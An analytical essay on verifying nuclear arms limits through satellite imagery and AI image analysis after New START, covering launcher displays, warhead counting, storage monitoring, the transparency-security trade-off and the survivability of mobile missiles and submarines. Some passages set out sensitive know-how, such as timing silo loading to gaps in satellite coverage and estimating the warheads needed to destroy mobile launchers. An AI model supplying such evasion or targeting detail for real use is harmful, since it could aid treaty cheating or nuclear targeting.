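Mobile launchers were hard to verify even when inspectors could visit. Once inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to lock the gates, and American inspectors saw Russia drive launchers out during that hour. Morić and Korda propose that launchers carry a code while at their base, or a simpler mark if a code would not fit or would reveal too much. Crews could remove or cover the simpler marks before going on patrol so that they would not help an attacker find the launchers. An unmarked launcher in a forest would therefore prove nothing, unlike an unmarked bomber. Morić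 and Korda reprint an old US government table that gives 1.5 metres as the resolution needed to detect a vehicle and 30 centimetres to tell one type from another. Software could count the launchers, with the kinds of error that detectors make on other vehicles. The count would cover only the launchers that the host chose to show. Morić and Korda accept this but point out that New START could not fully verify the number of mobile launchers either.

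### Counting warheads from space

The most ambitious step would use satellites to count re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. One missile can carry several. New START inspectors counted them on site, with a cover over them. In the new scheme, the inspecting side would choose a missile, and the host would remove the missile's nose cover and leave the re-entry vehicles exposed until a satellite had passed.

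A re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre wide at its base. At 30-centimetre resolution this is less than two pixels, so neighbouring cones could blur together. At 10 centimetres it is about five pixels, and a count looks feasible. The government table, however, gives 3 centimetres as the resolution for describing nuclear weapons components, a level of analysis that includes counting equipment. No publicly known satellite comes close to that. The table is a rule of thumb from the 1970s and 1980s and may be too strict for counting a few large cones. Morić and Korda illustrate this step with photographs taken from the ground rather than from orbit, and nobody seems to have published a trial.

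Timing may be a bigger problem than resolution. While the host opens the silo and takes off the nose cover, a crew might also have time to remove a warhead or two. For this reason, New START let inspectors keep the lifting equipment and vehicles in sight. Morić and Korda would instead name the missile too late for the host to change its load. They don't say how short the notice would have to be, and there may be no interval that is long enough to uncover the warheads but too short to remove one. A trial with real crews could settle whether there is.

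The alternative is a counting rule like START's, which assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The host would not have to uncover anything, but the rule can hide a build-up. All 400 deployed American ICBMs now carry one warhead each, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that about half could carry three. If the rule counted one warhead per missile, the United States could add some 400 warheads without changing its official total. If it counted three, the total would be far too high from the start.

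### Watching the storage sites

New START did not let inspectors into warhead stores. Morić and Korda would begin with stores that a state declares empty. Inspectors would visit to confirm this, and satellites would then monitor the sites for new construction or large deliveries. The proposal therefore involves some inspectors, but only after displays have built enough trust, and only at sites without weapons.

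At stores that do hold warheads, the host would stop all undeclared traffic by large vehicles. The monitoring state would look for breaches by comparing satellite radar images taken at different times. To make vehicle movements easier to detect, the host could cover the roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them that a lorry would move but wind would not. It could also place corner reflectors beside the road. These metal shapes return a strong radar echo, and radar could measure a shift of a few millimetres in their position. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would slow any removal of warheads and force the host to bring in heavy equipment. Cameras set at agreed angles and simple motion sensors on the doors could cover the time between satellite passes. Russia already collects some of this data with microwave and fence sensors at its warhead stores, and would only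 have to share it.

None of these measures could show how many warheads remained inside a store. Morić and Korda admit that satellites are unlikely to catch convoys regularly and could miss the transfer of a few weapons. In 2021, Niemeyer and Glaser, who works in the same Princeton programme as Morić, were more doubtful. They thought satellites could confirm limits on launchers but were unlikely to be the main way to confirm limits on warheads, which are small and can travel in inconspicuous vehicles. They also thought near-continuous satellite monitoring of a site would be difficult and perhaps impractical, even with large fleets.

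### Could a state load a silo unseen?

Displays would cover selected silos at agreed times. Between displays, a state might load a missile into a silo it had declared empty. Sandia's estimate is that loading a large Russian missile takes 12 hours, which is long enough to give satellites a fair chance of capturing the work. The job requires guards, a crane and a missile transporter, and the standards Morić and Korda cite suggest that images with a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres are enough to see the vehicles. Commercial images are far sharper, so detection depends mainly on when the satellites pass.

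Suppose that passes come at random, with an average gap of 6 hours. On average there will be two during a 12-hour loading, but sometimes there will be none. The Poisson distribution, which describes random events of this kind, gives the chance of none as

P(miss) = e^(−T/g) = e^(−12/6) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.14

where T is the loading time and g is the average gap. A state that loaded one missile would therefore have about a 14% chance of escaping notice. If it loaded ten on separate occasions, its chance of escaping every time would be e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion.

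These figures assume that every pass produces a usable image and that someone reads it correctly. If cloud or a failed detection spoils half the passes, the average gap between useful passes doubles to 12 hours. The chance of missing one loading then rises to 37%, and the chance of missing all ten to about 1 in 22,000. The figures for all ten also assume that the loadings are separate. If ten crews worked on neighbouring silos during the same 12 hours, a satellite would photograph all of them or none, and the chance of missing the whole operation would be 14% even if every pass were usable. However, few states could assemble ten sets of loading equipment without attracting attention.

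The assumption of random passes is the weakest, because orbits are predictable. A cheater can look up when each satellite will pass and start work at the beginning of the longest gap. If four optical satellites cross a silo field each day at 09:00, 10:30, 12:00 and 13:30, the average gap is still 6 hours, but nothing passes between 13:30 and 09:00 the next morning. A crew that starts at 14:00 will finish unseen at 02:00 and can do the same the next night, so its chance of escaping detection is 100% whether it works on one missile or ten.

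To be sure of at least one pass during any loading, the inspecting side must keep the longest gap between passes, not the average, shorter than the loading time. In this example, a fifth camera at noon would not shorten the longest gap, while one radar satellite at 23:00 would cut it to 10 hours and catch every 12-hour loading. Morić and Korda recognise that a state could time its work to avoid satellites, and they cite 2022 simulations by Morić in which commercial fleets passed often enough to detect a loading. Fleets have grown since. But a gap of just under 12 hours may still be too long. If a crew could stop halfway, close the silo door and drive its vehicles under cover before each pass, the longest gap would have to be shorter than the longest stage that the crew could not interrupt.

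A state could also load a missile in full view and call the work maintenance. New START did not require advance notice of loading. Morić and Korda suggest that a new agreement could, which would make any unannounced loading a breach in itself. They rely on patterns over time to catch disguised loadings, since a base where cranes visit silos far more often than maintenance requires would look suspicious. Software is well suited to logging these visits, but a pattern would take many visits to establish, so a single disguised loading would probably go undetected.

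### What the 2024 findings show

Morić and Korda argue that remote monitoring has already proved effective. They note that in January 2025, almost five years after the last inspection, the State Department found "with high confidence" that there had been no large Russian build-up. They conclude that significant violations, especially in the number of launchers, could be detected from a distance without Russian cooperation.

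This evidence is weaker than it looks. Russia apparently committed no large violation, so the case cannot show how often American analysts would catch one. The analysts also had a detailed, fairly recent inventory from twelve years of data exchanges, which becomes less useful as Russia moves or replaces missiles. NTM include intercepted signals and other secret sources, so the finding does not show what analysts could detect from satellite images alone, still less from the commercial images that governments could share.

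The department's suspicion that Russia slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 is more impressive. An excess of 15 warheads, for example, would be about 1% of the total allowed, and American analysts had not seen inside any missiles. But a suspicion is hard to raise with Russia or to defend in public.

Even if a rival perfectly counts the warheads on the missiles it selects, it will often miss a small violation because most missiles go unchecked. Suppose a state has 500 missiles and secretly adds warheads to some of them, and its rival picks missiles to check at random. The table gives the chance that the rival checks at least one altered missile in a year.

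| Missiles with extra warheads | 10 checks a year | 50 checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 10% | 41% |
| 50 of 500 | 65% | Over 99% |

New START allowed ten inspections of deployed weapons a year, each covering one missile. Morić and Korda argue that remote checks would disrupt a base less than a visit, so an agreement could allow more of them. This may be the best argument for CTM. A satellite's count is less trustworthy than an inspector's, but fifty slightly doubtful counts could deter cheating better than ten good ones. This advantage disappears if the inspected state can remove warheads before each display.

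Whether a violation is large enough to matter is a military question. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines, but this would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port. Bombers are the quickest to load, within days or weeks, and the United States has up to 800 weapons available for them. The next table shows what each method would probably detect.

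| Violation | NTM alone | NTM with displays | NTM with New START inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new silo field | Caught during construction | Caught during construction | Caught during construction |
| One missile in a silo declared empty | Could escape | Caught if the rival picks that silo and the image is clear | Caught if inspectors pick that silo |
| Hundreds of extra warheads on missiles | Suspicion, with a wide range of estimates | Probably caught within a year, if displays are frequent and honest | Probably caught within a year or two |
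| A few extra warheads on missiles | At most a suspicion, as in 2024 | Usually missed in any one year | Usually missed in any one year |
| Extra warheads in storage | Number unknown | Large movements only | Outside the treaty |

Morić and Korda sometimes claim more than this. They write in one passage that their measures could provide the same degree of transparency as New START, but in another that the chance of detecting a violation would at first be lower. The second claim fits the evidence better. They also point out that inspections rarely uncovered violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. With displays, too, if a state has agreed to open any silo on request and then refuses, its refusal is a warning sign even without an image.

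### Objections and replies

A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy. New START inspectors could use radiation detectors to check an object the host declared non-nuclear, and no sensor in orbit can do this. Morić and Korda reply that a display still sets an upper limit, because a missile showing three re-entry vehicles carries at most three warheads. A state that displayed dummies would waste its own allowance. They make one exception for warheads due for dismantlement, because a state could display a dummy, destroy it under an agreement to reduce forces, and keep the real warhead.

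Hidden stockpiles are a harder problem. Morić and Korda argue that a secret store would have to be large to matter militarily, and that a large store needs bunkers, several layers of fencing and sheltered loading areas, all of which a satellite can photograph. Commercial satellite images have revealed such construction in Belarus and the United States. But these discoveries do not show how many sites analysts have missed, and a state trying to hide a store could leave out the fences or put the store inside an existing base.

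Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic weapons, which have shorter ranges and which New START did not cover, while the United States has about 200. Russia says that it keeps these weapons in central storage, away from the launchers, but many regional stores are close to the units that would fire them. Halting traffic at these stores would reassure NATO, but it would burden Russia far more than the United States. Russia would presumably want something in return, perhaps limits on missile defence, but the proposal includes no such limits.

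New kinds of delivery system, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, would be hard to monitor under this scheme, because analysts need to know what a weapon looks like and where its owner keeps it before they can count it from space. Morić and Korda expect that inspectors would supply this information when they later returned, so their interim agreement would leave a gap in monitoring the fastest-changing parts of the arsenals.

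Military commanders may object to the disruption. A missile with its nose cover off cannot be launched, though losing one missile out of 400 for a few hours is a small loss. Morić and Korda maintain that none of the measures would significantly interfere with routine operations, but they also expect negotiators to make silo openings less of a surprise to avoid disruption, which would give a cheater more warning. Commanders might worry more about the displays than the disruption, because they could help an enemy plan an attack or because other countries could also watch them by satellite.

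### Political prospects

Morić and Korda designed the proposal around Russia's dislike of inspectors. When Putin suspended New START in 2023, he complained that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". But intrusive inspections are only part of the obstacle. Russia also stopped supplying data and notifications, which require no visitors and which CTM would depend on. Its 2025 offer to observe the old limits for another year included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

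Official statements since then concern arms control in general rather than this scheme, and they are discouraging. Two days before New START expired, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov said talks on strategic stability would need "far-reaching shifts" in the overall American approach to Russia. On the day it expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for the time being. In the United States, budget cuts at the State Department, the nuclear security agency's nonproliferation office and the office that oversees US intelligence have left fewer people to carry out any agreement.

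*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three major nuclear powers, but that there is more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons. This would favour the informal version of CTM over a treaty. An expert meeting in February 2026 also considered how AI tools might reduce nuclear risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

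Researchers are also examining the software that such monitoring would need. On 26 October 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US nonprofit, held a public discussion, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring* (2026), on how AI analysis of satellite images could help to monitor nuclear weapons. One of its fellows studies how biased training data might distort the interpretation of images of strategic weapons, according to the staff profile *Sara Al-Sayed*. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) describes Al-Sayed's earlier work with Morić and Glaser on artificial satellite images for a tabletop exercise in verification. Such exercises can test whether analysts read an image correctly, but a government would have to open a real silo to find out how quickly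 a crew can uncover a missile's warheads or remove one.

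## Why information that verifies can also be used to attack

A photograph of ten missile launchers at a base can help prove that a country is keeping within an agreed limit, but it also shows an enemy where the launchers are. This problem, that information proving compliance can also expose a state to attack, is called the transparency-security trade-off. It is most serious for a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons a state counts on having left to retaliate after an attack. A rival that could find all of these weapons might hope to destroy them in a counterforce strike, an attack on nuclear weapons rather than on cities or industry. AI makes the problem worse because a state can use the same launcher-detection software to verify a treaty and to find targets.

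### Why some deals are impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the trade-off as a bargain between a state that might secretly build weapons and a rival that wants to check. Both would save money by agreeing to a limit, but the first state will cheat if it expects to escape detection, so the deal needs a minimum level of monitoring. Closer monitoring catches more cheating but also tends to reveal unrelated information, such as a base's defences. The deal therefore also needs a maximum level of monitoring, beyond which the rival would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit the weaknesses it had found, than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level satisfies both sides, and they go on arming even though each would prefer a deal.

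The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where τ is the chance that monitors detect a secret weapons programme in a given period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the deal had collapsed. S is the most the state can gain from the deal, and so the most it can lose by cheating. The factor δ, slightly below 1, gives future gains a little less weight than present ones. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected loss, since the deal ends if the programme succeeds, which the rival would notice, or if it fails and monitors detect it.

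If S is 2, G is 5, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.99, monitors need at least an 11% chance of detecting a secret programme that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the programme's chance of success is 20%, they need a 31% chance of detecting it. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring, as do weapons that would greatly change the balance of power. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when there should be none.

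The maximum level of monitoring depends on what else the monitors would learn. Inspecting a civilian factory in a country with a free press reveals little, but inspecting a military plant in a secretive state may reveal the quality of other weapons or the weakness of the economy. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

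In the model, monitors can miss a violation but never raise a false alarm. This simplification matters for AI because real detectors do raise false alarms, and a state that might lose the benefits of a deal while obeying it has less reason to sign.

The historical cases fit the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They did not limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspections, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. A proposed US-Soviet freeze failed in 1964 but SALT I succeeded eight years later, a difference Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them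 at its own plants. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, such as a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of a security service. That service had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Likewise, a government that refuses to open a missile silo on request might be cheating, or it might fear that the visit or image would help an attacker, so the refusal is a weaker warning sign than advocates of satellite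 displays suggest.

### Vaynman's test for a new technology

A new way of monitoring can raise or lower both the minimum and the maximum. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) predicts a technology's effect from how it affects unilateral monitoring, demonstrable control and concealment.

Unilateral monitoring is observation that a state can carry out without the other side's consent. An agreement that relies only on this kind of monitoring exposes nothing new, because satellites would have taken the same pictures anyway. When unilateral monitoring improves, states can limit more kinds of weapons without admitting inspectors.

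Demonstrable control is the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove to the monitored state that the limit holds. Vaynman illustrates it with a human inspector. The host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around. It can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to control because the two sides can agree on its resolution and direction. Proving the limit is often harder than setting it, since the monitoring state may have to reveal how its equipment works. An old, well-understood device can therefore be more acceptable than a more capable new one.

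Concealment can help or harm a deal. A state that becomes better at hiding violations will face demands from its rival for closer monitoring, but one that becomes better at hiding secrets outside the deal can safely allow more access. Most new methods of concealment help a state hide both. The table gives Vaynman's judgements on two technologies.

| | Small satellites | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral monitoring | Much better | Faster and broader, but with unexpected failures |
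| Demonstrable control | Rarely an issue, because satellites stay outside the country | Very low, because the algorithms are secret and hard to explain |
| Hiding violations | Harder in general, though a state that knows what satellites can see can plan around them | Easier, through false images and tricks that mislead software |
| Hiding other secrets | Harder, so inspections have less left to expose | Perhaps slightly easier |
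| Effect on agreements | **More likely** | **Less likely** |

Vaynman expects AI to help with agreements that a state monitors using its own satellites. Difficulty arises when one state wants to use AI inside the other's facilities or on data the other has supplied. The monitored state used to have a fair idea of what it had to hide. Once a rival can use AI to combine thousands of small details, one that looks harmless might expose a weakness. The rival can't easily reassure the monitored state, because showing how its software works could reveal what its other military software can do.

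### Does the verdict still hold?

Satellites have improved largely as Vaynman expected. A French imaging satellite of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). The US company Planet's SkySats weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million each and resolve details 20 times finer. At the end of 2024, Planet's 21 SkySats could photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company planned to raise this to up to 30.

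No new agreement has followed, and New START has expired. Vaynman could still be right, because the claim was only that satellites make agreements easier, and other obstacles have grown. Morić makes the same point about the Cold War in slides on his 2023 article, *Nuclear stability in a world with overhead transparency*. Satellites made verification possible once governments wanted it, but they did not cause the political decisions that led to arms control.

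The treaties themselves give a better reason to doubt that satellites expose nothing new. Without a treaty, a state may put its launchers under roofs or jam a radar satellite. The bans in SALT and New START limited that freedom, so they could make a state more visible than it would otherwise be. Promising not to hide was a small concession when satellites passed once a day, but it is a much larger one if they pass every few minutes and software reads every image. A new treaty would probably need wider exemptions for mobile missiles than New START's.

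Vaynman's worry about AI has held up, because vision-language models can now combine images with other intelligence, which makes small disclosures riskier. One remedy Vaynman suggested was for rivals to develop a narrow tool together from the start, so that both would know its limits. This is a way of designing instruments to reveal less.

It now makes more sense, though, to judge satellites and AI together, because a government that relies on the new satellites also relies on AI to read their images. It is more useful to distinguish between the ways a government uses the two, especially between counting weapons and locating them.

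### Counting and locating

To check a limit on launchers, a rival has to know how many a state owns. If satellite images show nine in garrison on Monday, that count will still be useful on Friday, because a state takes far longer than that to build or scrap a launcher. An attacker has to know where each launcher will be when a warhead arrives. A launcher that drives away at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres.

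The area is π(vt)², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since someone last saw it, so doubling the time quadruples the area. The table assumes the launcher can drive in any direction and that a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, a rough figure for illustration.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Area to attack | Minimum number of warheads |
|---|---|---|
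| 5 minutes | 35 km² | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 310 km² | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 |
| 2 hours | 20,100 km² | Over 700 |
| 6 hours | 181,000 km² | 6,400 |

A six-hour-old photograph of a mobile missile launcher is good evidence for a count of launchers but almost useless to an attacker. To be sure of destroying that one launcher, the attacker would need about four times as many warheads as New START allowed either side to deploy.

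Persistent coverage reduces this protection. Morić calculated in 2022 that commercial radar satellites could already observe a given place in the northern hemisphere with an average gap of less than two hours, at a resolution of five metres or better. Thirty passes a day would cut the average gap to 48 minutes, in which time a launcher could move 32 kilometres. Software would then have to search about 3,200 square kilometres, distinguish the launcher from other heavy vehicles and determine whether it was the same one as before. To limit the search area to 35 square kilometres, satellites would have to pass every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

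Tracking also demands much greater accuracy than counting. A mistake in one observation hardly affects a count, because the analyst can look again the next day, but tracking errors accumulate. Suppose a system observes a launcher every ten minutes and recognises it correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it never loses the launcher in 12 hours, or 72 observations, is about 48%. At 99.9% accuracy the chance rises to 93%, but the chance of following 20 launchers for 12 hours without losing any is still only 24%. These figures understate the attacker's chances, because a good system would find many of the lost launchers again.

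Terrain helps the attacker by limiting where a mobile launcher can go. The Soviet SS-25 missile and its launcher together weighed more than 100 tonnes, and Long and Green (2014) point out in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that only some roads could carry that load. On a road without turnings, a launcher that has driven for half an hour must be somewhere along a 40-kilometre stretch. With the same three-kilometre radius, covering that stretch would take seven warheads instead of 45. Software could sort years of satellite images to show which roads the crews use and where they tend to stop.

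Even after an attacker finds a launcher, someone has to order the strike, crews have to retarget the missiles, and an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis which found that the US Air Force could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes, and the force has since had two upgrades. AI can shorten the search and perhaps the planning, but not the flight. Even if satellites watched the launcher continuously until the attacker fired, it could still move while the missile was in the air. To hit it after it moved, the attacker would need weapons that can change course in flight, or aircraft and drones that wait overhead.

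For silos, there is little difference between counting and locating, because anyone who has counted them knows where they are, and they don't move. An attacker could still benefit from knowing which silos are loaded. If a state has 300 silos but keeps missiles in only 100, an attacker who doesn't know which are loaded must aim at all 300. Displays that revealed the loaded silos would let the attacker use two-thirds fewer warheads, at least until the host moved the missiles. The host would therefore want each display to cover a small sample, although a larger sample would be a better check on cheating.

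### Submarines

A count of missile submarines in port stays useful for verification for weeks, but a submarine's location goes out of date much faster. A day after diving, a submarine travelling at ten kilometres an hour can be anywhere in 181,000 square kilometres of ocean. An attacker could track it with far fewer sightings than a launcher on land would require, but satellites cannot provide them.

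For part of the Cold War, the United States used underwater microphones to follow Soviet submarines closely. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends towards the layer where it travels slowest and stays trapped there, so it can carry for hundreds of miles. A network of microphones on the seabed picked up Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which gave American crews a rough area to search. American submarines then followed the Soviet ones, sometimes for a whole patrol, and collided with them at least three times in 1970.

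From the 1970s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay close to home in shallow water, where sound carries less far. The United States responded by towing microphones behind ships and, reportedly, by tapping Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew which were at sea. Long and Green rely partly on such recollections because most records of the tracking remain secret.

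AI might revive such tracking by separating a submarine's faint sounds from the noise of the sea. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a US Navy research effort that tried to train software to track submarines better than people can. Sensors in narrow straits could detect passing submarines, and underwater drones might then follow them. But Horowitz doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent enough for this. The drones carry too little power and can't easily send messages through water, and even watching the known straits would take an enormous number of sensors. Progress in tracking may therefore depend as much on better batteries and communications as on better algorithms.

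Submarines also differ greatly in how much noise they make. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China's current missile submarines are about a hundred times as noisy as American and Russian ones. China has six and keeps one at sea. The analysis predicts that in a crisis, US and allied forces would confine them to protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

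### How many launchers would survive

A disarming attack has to destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear force, so the size of that force matters a great deal. If an attack destroys each launcher independently with probability p, the chance that none of the rival's n launchers survives is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
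|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 20 | 0.2 | 82% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher has almost no hope of disarming a state that has 100 of them. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 100 is better than one in three. Tracking can therefore improve for years with little effect on the safety of a large force, until another modest improvement puts it at serious risk. A state with 20 launchers reaches that point much sooner.

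However, it is a poor assumption that the launchers are independent, because they share weaknesses. They use the same radio codes, follow the same orders and look alike to the same detector. Long and Green cite a report that US intelligence once found a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let the United States block the high command's orders to missile forces, submarines and aircraft all at once. Extra launchers would have given the Soviet Union little protection against this flaw, which it apparently fixed later.

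A second calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the attacker has made a breakthrough, such as breaking the code in which crews report their positions, and can destroy each launcher with probability 99%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it has made no breakthrough, or the host has found out and changed the code, and the probability is only 54%. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all 100 launchers are destroyed is now 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 29%, instead of 0.003%. For 20 launchers, it rises from 12% to 65%.

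Shared errors can also ruin an attack. In the same example, there is a one-in-five chance that about 46 of the 100 launchers survive, which would be a catastrophe for the attacker. If its software had mistaken one kind of lorry for a launcher, it could be wrong across the whole country and might not learn this until the missiles had landed. A cautious attacker would worry about that one chance in five and have no real confidence in a strike. AI can still frighten the defender, which would worry about the 29% and cannot disprove it because a good breakthrough leaves no trace.

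### Can an attacker find mobile missiles?

Experts disagree about how close any state is to these probabilities. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that hardening and concealment, the two traditional ways of protecting nuclear weapons, are both failing because more accurate missiles threaten hardened silos and better remote sensing threatens hidden launchers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), by the strategist Paul Bracken, presents the search for such launchers as the leading example of how AI, drones and cloud computing can work together in war.

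Sceptics who doubted that mobile missiles could be found long pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when US aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green consider the comparison with nuclear forces misleading. The United States had not mapped Iraq's launch sites and hiding places before the war, and Iraqi crews received orders by landline or courier, which left little radio traffic to intercept. A nuclear force that avoided radio altogether would be slow to receive an order to retaliate. The aircraft also had to locate each launcher precisely, whereas a nuclear warhead can miss by a kilometre or more and still destroy its target.

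Their better comparison is the American search for Soviet mobile missiles. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find them, and the official standard was to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the force. One method was to listen to the crews. If a crew repeatedly reported being at a coded location, and satellite images then showed the launcher at a particular clearing, analysts would know what the code meant the next time. How well this worked is uncertain. The US National Security Agency's history has two pages on its part in the search, but censors removed all the text before release. A drone meant to follow launchers continuously never entered service. Just meeting the official standard would still have left 25 to 50 of every 100 launchers.

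Other analysts stress what the hiding state can do. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that most scholarship assumes crews will operate their launchers badly. In MacDonald's model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles survivable today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* examined an earlier US plan for radar satellites. It concluded that fairly simple measures could prevent the satellites from following Chinese launchers continuously, but the launchers' survival was still not guaranteed because the US arsenal was so large.

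Morić accepts that constant observation may soon make it possible to locate launchers, but argues that destroying them would be much harder. An attacker would need more than one warhead for each vehicle and would have to destroy them all at once. It would also have to hit silos, bombers, submarines and command posts, and Morić does not think the United States has enough weapons to do this. Horowitz adds that tracking data must reach the weapons in time, while the other side is actively hiding. Both arguments apply most strongly to an attack on Russia, and less to one on a country with a few dozen launchers.

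Two attacks in June 2025 gave both sides new evidence. Israel says it destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of the force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in later ones. In the same month, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and hit about 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. CSIS sees these attacks as a sign that mobile and unprotected forces are becoming harder to keep safe. It considers them better comparisons than the Scud hunt because both attackers had prepared in secret for a long time.

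Both attacks fell far short of a disarming strike. By Israel's own figures, two-thirds of Iran's launchers survived, even though Israel had smuggled drones into the country beforehand. If Iran's missiles had carried nuclear warheads, even a small fraction of the first wave would have been a disaster. Russia's bombers were parked in the open, where they were easy to count and hit, so the Ukrainian attack is weak evidence about launchers that move and hide. It does show how cheaply an attacker can destroy weapons once it has located them.

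CSIS ran its own calculations for China using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang published in 2020. In those calculations, no Chinese silo would survive a US nuclear strike today, and only two or three silo-based missiles would survive one in 2035. Mobile missiles would do better if China had already dispersed them in a crisis, but a strike in the 2030s might still leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend heavily on the assumed chances of detection and on the assumption that China would not fire its missiles before the attack arrived.

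The significance of such a result depends partly on how many surviving warheads are enough to deter. Morić holds that any real chance of retaliation is enough, since no rational leader would risk losing several cities. CSIS points out that supporters of missile defence hope to intercept at least 30 warheads, so a Chinese planner could not safely assume that any would get through. But CSIS also calls it dangerous for the United States to try to exploit the advantage. A strike on China would use too many of the warheads the United States needs against Russia, and the non-nuclear alternatives would require control of Chinese airspace or more cruise missiles than might be available.

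The United States now has to hide launchers as well as find them. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) questions whether new US Army and Marine Corps missile launchers would survive against China, and argues that defeating Chinese surveillance may be crucial. Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in two years. They also expect the same technologies to help defenders, for example by letting many small satellites replace a few vulnerable early-warning ones and by providing new ways to deceive an attacker.

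On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right to doubt that Russia's large and varied force is vulnerable, or that well-hidden launchers are in general. The case for vulnerability is stronger for small forces, launchers still in their garrisons and submarines that are noisy or few. Nobody outside government can say whether some state has already made a breakthrough that exposes a rival's whole force, and the states that fear one may not know either.

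### What a fearful state might do with AI

A state that doubts its second-strike capability may act on that doubt even if the danger is exaggerated. Horowitz argues that the less confident nuclear powers are in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. A state confident that its forces would survive an attack has time to check a warning, but one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a reason to let software speed up its response or to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz thinks this may help explain why the United States has shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of its nuclear system, while Russia has explored a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more strongly tempted.

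The danger would be greatest early, when people tend to trust a new technology more than they should. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Later, after accidents or disappointments, operators may trust the technology too little and ignore a good warning. With more experience, their trust should better match the system's real performance.

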